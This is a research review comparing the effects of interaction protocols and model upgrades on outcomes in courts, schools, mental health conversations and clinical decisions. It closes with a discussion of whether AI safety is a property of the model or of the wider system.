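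*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* points out that judges often ignore the advice and that most places can't require them to follow it. A stricter handoff rule would raise compliance, but in Dane County it would have made officials follow a score that made more mistakes than they did.

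### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

The largest trial of an LLM with working judges took place in Pakistan, where 2.26 million cases were waiting at the end of 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges across 118 courts to three groups in *Courts of Tomorrow*. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. JudgeGPT combined GPT-4 with a searchable database of 129,235 documents, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Only about a quarter of the judges had used an LLM before.

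Judges with the specific training were more likely to adopt the tool. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the assistant and the training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. As with Penda's coaching, a capable model did more when people were trained to use it.

The evidence about training comes from a smaller comparison than the total suggests. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers split a final batch of 362 judges between the general course with JudgeGPT and the general course alone. The entry also mentions a warning about invented content for judges who had JudgeGPT with the general course. If the other judges with JudgeGPT didn't see that warning, it could explain some of the difference in use.

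The trial's main result also measures speed rather than safety. Faster resolution helps people who have waited years for a judgment, but a case counts as resolved even if the judge accepted an invented precedent. Reviewers who read only the judgment could miss that error, just as reviewers of medical records can miss errors that a second examination would reveal. Checking the citations in a random sample of judgments from each group, and tracking how often higher courts overturned them, would show whether the faster judgments were less reliable.

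## What does the evidence from education show?

In education, the worry is that students perform better while they have AI but learn less. Their homework marks go up, so nobody may notice until they have to work alone. This also matters for safety in other fields, because people who never learned a skill are poorly equipped to check an AI that does the work for them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help did much worse on a later test without AI.

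### One model, two prompts

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam without AI. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

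The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. The GPT Base classes also had a chat window running GPT-4, with a short system prompt instructing it to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions. The GPT Tutor classes had the same window and model with a much longer prompt. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes both prompts. The longer one instructed GPT-4 to ask what the student had tried, start with the smallest useful hint and never give the full solution. It also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. For a problem about parallel lines, the notes instructed the model to begin by asking what the student knew about the lines' slopes.

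| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 13.7 points higher (a 48% gain) | 36.1 points higher (a 127% gain) |
| Exam score, nobody has AI | 32.1% | 5.4 points lower (a 17% loss) | 0.4 points lower (no detectable difference) |

This is among the best-controlled tests of a protocol in any field. The two AI groups had the same model weights, chat window, lessons and exam. Neither group had the AI during the exam, so its answers couldn't inflate the scores. The 5-point gap between the two groups therefore strongly supports the weak claim.

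The experiment doesn't show that GPT Tutor helped anyone learn. Its students did more than twice as well in practice as students with textbooks but no better in the exam, so the school could have avoided the harm just as well by not giving students AI. A rough calculation from the published standard error suggests that the true effect on exam scores could be anything from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus AI tutor, also warns against reading the result as a learning gain.

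Students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A company that relied on student satisfaction would have missed the harm from GPT Base and seen a benefit from GPT Tutor that didn't exist.

The comparison between GPT Tutor and GPT Base is less clean because GPT Tutor's prompt withheld answers from students but also gave the model correct solutions. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The supplied solutions probably explain most of GPT Tutor's lead on the practice problems. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers estimate by regression that GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points, a gain as large as GPT Tutor's.

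The exam loss seems to have a different cause. Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer. When GPT-4 was prone to logical errors on a practice problem, they did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the AI as a crutch, and that copying did more damage than misinformation. If so, much of the harm would have occurred even with a model that never made a mistake. The data aren't enough to settle this, because the estimated exam loss of 3.5 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right could be due to chance.

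### When plain chat helps

Plain chat doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use any AI tool, and nearly all who did used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference could be due to chance.

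The most likely reason the results differed from Turkey's is that students asked the AI for different things. Of the Middlebury students who used AI, 61% used it only to help them work, mostly by explaining concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. Graders rated the essays of that 9% far above the control group's (an effect size of 1.50), but a week later, without AI, the advantage had disappeared. This is weak evidence, because the group probably had fewer than ten people and they had chosen to use AI that way. The tasks also differed. The students in Turkey could copy answers to maths problems, whereas the Middlebury students had a fixed half-hour to learn a topic, which made explanations more useful.

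Experiments that assign learners a way of working with AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave learners the same AI tool and randomised how the researchers steered them to use it. In four of these, the steering raised later test scores. The effect size was 0.18 for a hint-giving prompt in Turkey, 0.22 for written guidance in a study by Gallegos, and 0.13 to 0.14 when Kreijkes and colleagues required students to take notes. Hou and colleagues found an effect of 0.78 from a structured sequence of prompts, but this is so much larger than the others that the experiment needs repeating. In the other two experiments, students learned no more from Bassner and colleagues' scaffolded tutor than from ChatGPT, and Franco and colleagues' written guidance led students to paste questions into the AI less but did not raise their exam scores.

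Structure therefore usually helps a little when the tool stays the same. How much harm it prevents depends on what students would otherwise do, and students doing unsupervised homework may behave more like those in Turkey than those at Middlebury. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to an AI with those they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over those years could explain part of the drop.

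### AI tutors that worked

Several well-known successes combined a structured protocol with other features, and none of them had a plain-chat group. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had each student learn one topic from a purpose-built AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture. Students learned more from the tutor, at least in the short term. The result is more impressive because active learning is a demanding comparison, but the trial can't show whether ordinary ChatGPT would have done as well.

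Tutor CoPilot uses a different protocol, in which the AI advises a human tutor and never talks to the student. In a 2024 trial, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues at Stanford gave it to about half of 900 tutors, who taught 1,800 American schoolchildren online. Students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lower-rated tutors. The other tutors had no AI tool, so the trial measured the combined effect of the model and the protocol. A third group of tutors with a plain chatbot would have shown how much the design of the advice contributed.

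In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching. A human tutor read each message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it.

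| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row measures learning better, because students answered that question without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there is promising but not established, since its uncertainty interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Its lead over hints is much more certain. But LearnLM differed from an ordinary chatbot in its training, prompt, access to an explanation of each student's misconception, and human supervision, and any of these could have produced the benefit.

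The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with at most a one- or two-character change, and a later review found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44.3%). LearnLM kept asking questions after students had understood, and some became frustrated and lost interest. A rule against giving answers can cause the same problem, and a student working alone at home has no tutor to step in.

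### Study modes in the classroom

AI companies now offer study modes, which guide students with questions and hints instead of just giving answers. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Google's version, Guided Learning, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used it for about half of their lessons over eight weeks, and the rest had standard lessons. An outside organisation wrote the tests. Guided Learning raised scores with an effect size of 0.258 (interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

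Unlike the Turkish experiment, this trial found a gain in learning, but only in comparison with lessons without AI. No classrooms used Gemini's ordinary chat, so we can't tell how much the study mode added. The teachers also set the objectives, wrote starter prompts, had students work in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so a difference in training doesn't explain the gain. Google's own team says that the intervention was not a technological fix and that the teachers' work was essential.

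Students who were already good at maths gained more. Each standard deviation of prior skill added 0.195 to the effect size, so those who started behind benefited much less than average. The team suspects that low motivation and difficulty with reading or using computers limited their gains. If that is right, a better tutoring model may not help these students unless the lesson around it changes too.

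*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) studies AI tools that teachers design for their own courses. It covers 42 instructors and 7,200 students. Courses switched between AI and control in their second term, so each course could be compared with itself. Instructors had to choose their measures of learning before they knew whether AI or control came first, so they couldn't pick whichever measure favoured the AI. But they left out the scores of students in the AI classes who didn't agree to share their data, which could overstate the AI's benefit if weaker students refused more often.

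### When the structure comes off

Students in Sierra Leone rarely tried to get around the structure. Only 5.0% of their conversations focused on getting direct answers. But they were in a classroom, with a partner beside them and a teacher who had chosen the mode, whereas a student at home can open ordinary chat instead.

In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025) tested whether good habits formed while using a structured prompting form would last without it. They studied 58 students in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. For two lab sessions, 26 of the students had to use the form to write their requests to a GPT model. They chose whether to understand, write or debug code, then filled in fields that made them spell out the question. The other 32 used ChatGPT freely. In a third session, all 58 used ChatGPT freely.

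Students given the form wrote a larger share of clear coding requests and wrote more of the text themselves instead of pasting it. Both differences disappeared in the third session. The form made no detectable difference to test scores or completed tasks in either of the sessions the researchers analysed. The improvements in prompting are also uncertain, because the researchers compared many features of the prompts and found few differences between the groups. The study had so few students that it could also have missed a modest effect on learning.

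Afterwards, 60% of the students who had used the form wanted only ordinary ChatGPT and 12% wanted only the form, so most would probably have turned the form off if they could. Many saw no added value in the form or were used to working with ChatGPT. Almost half of the students using the form had sent three or fewer prompts in a session, compared with a quarter of those using ChatGPT freely, so some may have avoided the form by using the AI less.

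Ma and colleagues cite this experiment beside one in which guidance around an AI course assistant reduced unfocused questions and requests to copy assignments. Fewer bad requests don't guarantee better work, however. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (2023) reports no significant difference in how well learners did maths tasks with an LLM under different kinds of guidance. The guidance made learners more confident about using the LLM, but their confidence fell once they tried real problems.

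For a company, this suggests that a scaffold may help while it is on, but two sessions with it don't change behaviour afterwards. To measure the effect of an off switch, a trial could give one group a compulsory study mode, let a second group turn it off at any time, and test both without AI. If the second group learned less, being able to turn the mode off would matter as much as its design.

### Did anyone vary the model?

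None of these trials randomly assigned students to an older or a newer model. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, but in every AI classroom at once, and students took tests only at the start and end of the trial.

The closest evidence is a comparison across studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 university studies with 7,229 participants. The average effect size of having AI was 0.455 with GPT-3.5 and 0.329 with GPT-4, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the seven factors examined, only the teaching method made a significant difference. The effect size was 1.026 when students learned collaboratively and 0.351 when they learned individually with tailored support.

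This supports the comparative claim, since the way students worked mattered and the model didn't, but the support is weaker than it first appears. Studies that used GPT-4 may have differed from the others in subject, students and tests, which could hide a real benefit of the better model. With seven factors tested, there is also about a 30% chance that at least one would look significant even if none mattered. Two-thirds of the results came from students' ratings of themselves, and the Turkish students showed that such ratings can be wrong about learning.

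Newer models may also make the comparison harder to run. Google says it has built LearnLM's teaching skills into its main Gemini models, so some of the behaviour that Bastani and colleagues had to prompt for in 2023 is now trained into the model. A 2026 model in plain chat might ask students what they have tried before it helps. It would also be far more likely than GPT-4 to have the right answer, so a student who insisted on being given the answer could copy it with less risk of being marked wrong.

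## How much does a better model add?

Most of the trials described so far used a single model, so they can't show what a better one would have added. Tests of models without users leave little doubt that recent ones know more and make fewer errors. But this may not lead their users to make better decisions, and only a handful of experiments have tested this by giving people models of different strength.

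### Models tested alone

*PSEBench* (2026) measures how well models sort reports of patient-safety events, which are incidents that harmed a patient or could have. On its first measure of accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 90.2% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 94.6%, cutting errors by almost half. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model of the same generation as GPT-5, scored 71.9%. A service that runs a small model to save money could therefore lose far more accuracy than the upgrade from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 adds.

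General factual accuracy has improved too. In the benchmark that Clio cites, GPT-5 made major errors far less often than o3. Nobody appears to have published a comparable update for legal research tools.

Newer models are not better at everything. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of an LLM. They sent each case to the chatbots as one message containing every relevant fact, and the chatbots chose one of four levels of urgency. The test included both an older and a newer version from each of four model families.

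| Older and newer model | Change in overall accuracy | Change in emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

Only 28 of the cases were emergencies, so a 3.6-point difference is a single case and the last column shows very little. The 15 chatbots together recognised 94.4% of emergencies, which left little room for improvement. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent.

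The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent than others but set the boundaries between urgency levels in different places. A relabelling rule fitted to each chatbot raised accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, although it has only worked on reworded versions of the same cases. Changing the system prompt to ask for a one-sentence recommendation instead of one of four labels raised overall accuracy from 53.2% to 58.9%, a bigger gain than two of the four model upgrades brought.

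### Retraining for dangerous conversations

Retraining has produced its largest measured safety gains in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on a chatbot. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of result.

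| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired responses in live traffic, by OpenAI's estimate | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses in OpenAI's automated tests, August and October models | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

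The live-traffic row reflects changes to both the model and the protocol. OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It credits both the new model and the added safeguards for the fall in bad responses about self-harm. The other two rows compare the models themselves.

The automated scores are the most striking, but they should also be discounted the most. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Almost any new model would score better on cases chosen because the old one failed. The clinicians' ratings are more reassuring because they are human judgements and still show a large improvement. However, OpenAI organised the exercise, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71%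 to 77% of the time.

The retraining did not make the model more accurate in general. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.

### Tests by others since then

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, is the closest thing to an outside check. The researchers took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They replayed each stretch to a new model, which wrote its own reply to every user message. An LLM judge then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The new model's replies never entered the history, so the test shows how a model responds once a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong.

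In the original chats, which were mostly with GPT-4o, 86.2% of the tested replies showed delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, 50.3% did. Much of that 36-point improvement came from selection, because the researchers had picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly. This selection effect is a reason to discount OpenAI's automated scores.

GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour, about 35 points below the fresh GPT-4o run, and that gap is a fairer measure of what the upgrades achieved. It also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the cases that called for it, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. But newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-4 Turbo showed less delusional behaviour (32.3%) than the newer GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite (56.0%).

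Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation also raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm, from 30.0% to 41.1%. A service can limit how much history a model sees without retraining it, so this effect depends partly on the protocol. In May 2026 OpenAI described a change of this kind, in which ChatGPT uses safety summaries to recognise risks that become clear only over time.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether each release was safer than the last. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compares OpenAI's models with the mental health app Ash, found harmful responses to prompts about self-harm and suicide in 12% of cases with GPT-5, 44% with GPT-5.1 and 29% with GPT-5.2. It reports a similar jump for eating disorders. Yet GPT-5.2 "stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses" in 300 role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic, according to Axios'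 *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The tests used different conversations and probably different definitions of harm, so a company shouldn't rely on either alone.

An upgrade can also reduce one risk while increasing another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, using the same scripted messages and system prompt for both. An automated judge scored the replies out of 10. The score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation about panic attacks, the advice safety score fell from 9.68 to 7.64. The combined score barely moved, so a developer tracking only that score would have missed both changes.

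### People with stronger and weaker models

All of those tests measured only the model's reply. The gains from a better model look different when a person has to use the reply.

The gains from better models were clear in translation. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 LLMs or no AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. A new numbered generation of GPT used about 70 times as much computing power as the last, which corresponds to 22.7% less time and an effect size of 0.33 on quality. Slower translators saved far more time than faster ones.

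A year later, in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%. On tasks involving analysis and writing, the quality of the models' own answers rose by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best averaged above 6 out of 7. But people using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

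People with weak models improved on the model's drafts, while people with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model produced alone. A grade of 5 doubled their pay, and pasting in a top model's answer would usually have earned it, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the drop in quality. Perhaps they never asked for a complete answer, or they rewrote a good one. Translators who paste in a text get a finished translation back, which may be why better models helped them more. Merali tested only a plain chat interface, so nobody knows how much of the lost quality a better protocol would have recovered.

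*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a similar gap. It analyses data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 39% | 71% |
| Gain to people using it, who scored 55.5% alone | 16 points | 24 points |
| Switches from a right answer to a wrong one | 12.3% | 8.6% |

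The models differed by 32 points, but what they added for users differed by only 8 points, which could be due to chance. The last row matters for safety because a better model seems to lead fewer people to abandon a correct answer. People using GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, unlike the doctors in the diagnostic trials.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people to answer questions about a 406-page flight manual with the help of an AI assistant. Everyone used the same interface and manual search, but the researchers randomly assigned each person a small, medium or large Llama model. People with the medium model were clearly more accurate than those with the small one. The large model brought no further detectable gain, though with fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest one. People rated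 the small model about as highly as the large one, so their ratings would not have revealed which model led to more mistakes.

The best evidence on medical decisions is still the Oxford trial, in which Bean and colleagues found no measurable difference between people using three models of unequal strength. No 2026 trial appears to have randomly assigned patients, doctors or lawyers to an older or newer model.

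### Six clinical settings

A hospital might ask why people are in the process at all if a strong model could do better without them. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes keeping the combination of person and AI only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

They applied the rule to two published studies of doctors reading chest X-rays and images of possible melanomas, with image-reading models rather than LLMs. The data cover 8,723 reads. In each read, one clinician judged one case by giving a probability *p* that the patient has the condition. The outcome *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and the score is 1 − (*p* − *y*)². A doctor who gives a 90% chance to a patient with the condition scores 0.99, and one who gives 60% scores 0.84.

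| Setting | Assisted clinician compared with clinician alone | Assisted clinician compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
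| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians but lower than the AI alone. Chance could explain the gain over unaided clinicians in the two chest X-ray settings with a patient history. The gap between assisted clinicians and the AI alone is more consistent, although it is borderline for melanoma without explanations.

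The six results come from only two studies, so they are not all independent. The gaps are also small, and some may reflect how confidently doctors stated their views. A doctor who says 85% where the AI says 95% gets a lower score but would probably treat the patient the same way.

### Should the person do less?

Some people conclude from results like these that, once a model is strong enough, the best protocol gives the person less to do. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone also outscored the doctors using it, and in Merali's, the strongest models outscored the professionals. On this view, much of the effort put into showing advice in the right order goes toward limiting how much people worsen good advice.

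The usual reply is that average accuracy leaves out the severity of errors, which matters most for safety. Khosravi and Huo's score treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad when the doctor is equally wrong about both. In an invented example, a model alone makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous, while a doctor using it makes 700, 5 of them dangerous. The model alone is more accurate, but the doctor using it is safer if a dangerous error is more than about 14 times as bad as a minor one.

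That argument holds only if people catch the dangerous errors, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the Nigerian study, health workers followed good and bad recommendations almost equally often, but in Dembrower's breast-screening study, adding one radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found. Relying on the model to flag uncertain cases may also not work. Weilnhammer's chatbots missed 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time.

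Hospitals and courts have a reason to keep a person in charge regardless of accuracy, because someone has to explain the decision and answer for it. But if that person can't tell good advice from bad, signing off makes them accountable but doesn't make the decision any safer.

"AI alone" also often describes a situation that doesn't exist outside the test. Before the AI was tested, somebody had already taken the X-ray or written up the case, which nobody has done at first contact with a patient. Some tasks also need both a person and an AI. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark on which the AI alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

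The case for a smaller human role is good for narrow tasks with complete inputs and a checkable outcome, such as reading low-risk scans, but weak for open consultations. The MASAI rule fits this pattern, since it removed the second radiologist from most scans but kept the first.

### The studies side by side

The most useful comparisons come from studies that varied both the protocol and the model. None of the studies below tested people making live decisions under every combination of the two.

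| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues | Eight protocols, two models | Radiologists, knee scans | Protocol 6.4 points, model under 3 | Simulated protocols; stronger model tested only alone |
| Lopez and colleagues | Prompts, GPT-4o or GPT-5 | Hospital cases | Upgrade cut diagnoses lost to anchoring by 19.4 points; prompts recovered the other 10.4 | Scripted clinician |
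| *CARE-BENCH* | One-sentence prompt, 11 models | Patient stories | Prompt raised the bottom and top scores by 16 and 13 points; models 17 to 19 apart | No people; generic prompt |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, March version | Exam or patient format, five models | Underlying scenarios | Format 6.4 points; best and worst models 15.9 or 5.6 apart | No people; rival products |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Two prompts, four upgrades | Psychiatric cases | Prompt +5.7 points; upgrades −5.4 to +25.0 | No people; different scoring for each prompt |

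Neither the protocol nor the model consistently mattered more. The protocol mattered more for the radiologists, but upgrading the model reduced anchoring more than changing the protocol did, and the choice of model usually mattered at least as much as the test format.

Other studies changed only one of the two.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Hint-giving or plain prompt | GPT-4, lessons, exam | 5.0 points on an exam without AI | Hint-giving prompt also contained solutions |
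| Tan and colleagues | Structured or minimal prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, app | +16.6 points for comprehensive chats; no detectable change in safety | Heavy dropout |
| Liu and Wu | Reminder when doctor and AI disagree | GPT-5.2, cases | +12.5 points in accuracy | 24 doctors per group |
| Qazi and colleagues | Accuracy ratings and traffic lights | ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations | +7.6 points in reasoning score | Other LLMs supplied the ratings |
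| Ma and colleagues | Scaffold or open chat | Chat model, documents | +2.4 points in coverage | Uneven dropout; second model filled in the scaffold |
| Bean and colleagues | Three models | Open chat, scenarios | No detectable difference between users | Models from 2024 |
| Riedl and Weidmann | GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B | Chat, questions | 8 points between users' gains, within chance | Multiple-choice questions, not safety decisions |
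| Merali, consultants and other professionals | 13 models | Chat site, tasks | No detectable change in assisted quality | Measures productivity, not safety |
| OpenAI | August or October GPT-5 | Test conversations | +65.3 points on psychosis and mania | Company's own graders; cases chosen for difficulty |
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 | Replayed chats | About 35 points less delusional behaviour | 18 users; LLM judge |

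When people had to act on the advice, changing the protocol moved results by 2 to 17 points and changing the model moved them by 0 to 8. This modestly favours the claim that protocol does more than the model. The points measure different things, from exam marks to how thoroughly a chatbot asked questions, so averaging them would be meaningless. Researchers also tend to test protocols they expect to work, whereas several of the model comparisons used whatever models were available. Where the reply itself can do the harm, as with delusions and self-harm, the largest measured gains came from new models.

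Comparisons across studies are weaker still, because the people, tasks and dates may differ along with the thing of interest.

| Studies | Varied | Roughly the same | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues; Everett and colleagues | Plain chat or set workflow | GPT-4, cases, scoring | 5 to 8 points in favour of the workflow | A year apart; smaller estimate could be due to chance |
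| Choi and colleagues; *AI-Powered Lawyering* | GPT-4 or o1-preview | Law students, open chat | Slight gain with GPT-4; 10% to 28% with o1-preview where it clearly helped | Different assignments; relative gains, not points |
| Fan and colleagues' pooled studies | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | University students | Effect sizes of 0.455 and 0.329, within chance | Different subjects and tests |

### The trial that is still missing

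There appears to be no full two-by-two trial of model and protocol with people making medical, legal or educational decisions. Jahani and colleagues tested all four combinations, but for image generation and with users' own prompts. Hua and colleagues tested three companies' models with and without an instruction to ask questions first, but on scripted patients. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) reports that structured prompts can compensate for a weaker model, which would make protocols less valuable as models improve. Its study with people can't test this, because the 50 participants used their own AI models and tried the different kinds of prompt in a set order.

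Such a trial could be smaller than the Chinese trial of DeepSeek, which enrolled 6,360 people. In the invented headache example, the structured protocol added 20 percentage points with the old model and 10 with the new one. By a rough calculation, about 250 people making one decision each would give an 80% chance of detecting the protocol's average effect. Showing that the protocol helps less with the new model would take about 2,250. Showing that the protocol adds more than the new model does would mean distinguishing 80% (old model, structured protocol) from 75% (new model, open chat). That would take about 1,100 people in each of those two groups, or 4,400 across all four.

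## Which failures can a protocol not prevent?

An interaction protocol controls what passes between a person and an AI system. It can do little about what someone later does with the answer, or about what a model does while working unsupervised for hours.

### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails. A model also can't tell whether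 the essay it is drafting is a student's homework.

Some researchers conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links already protect against phishing this way. They also think a company can recognise misuse more easily by reviewing hundreds of an account's past requests together than by judging each request as it arrives.

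This supports interaction protocols less than it might seem to. An email scanner is not an interaction protocol, and a fraudster can lie in answer to any sequence of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude over-reliance on medical or legal advice from their essay's scope, and they say that studying models makes sense for that kind of harm, which is what most of the medical and legal trials are about.

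In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still consider refusing all requests for nude images a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing all requests for emails. By that reasoning, a defence may still belong in a model that lacks the context if refusing every such request does little harm to legitimate users. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

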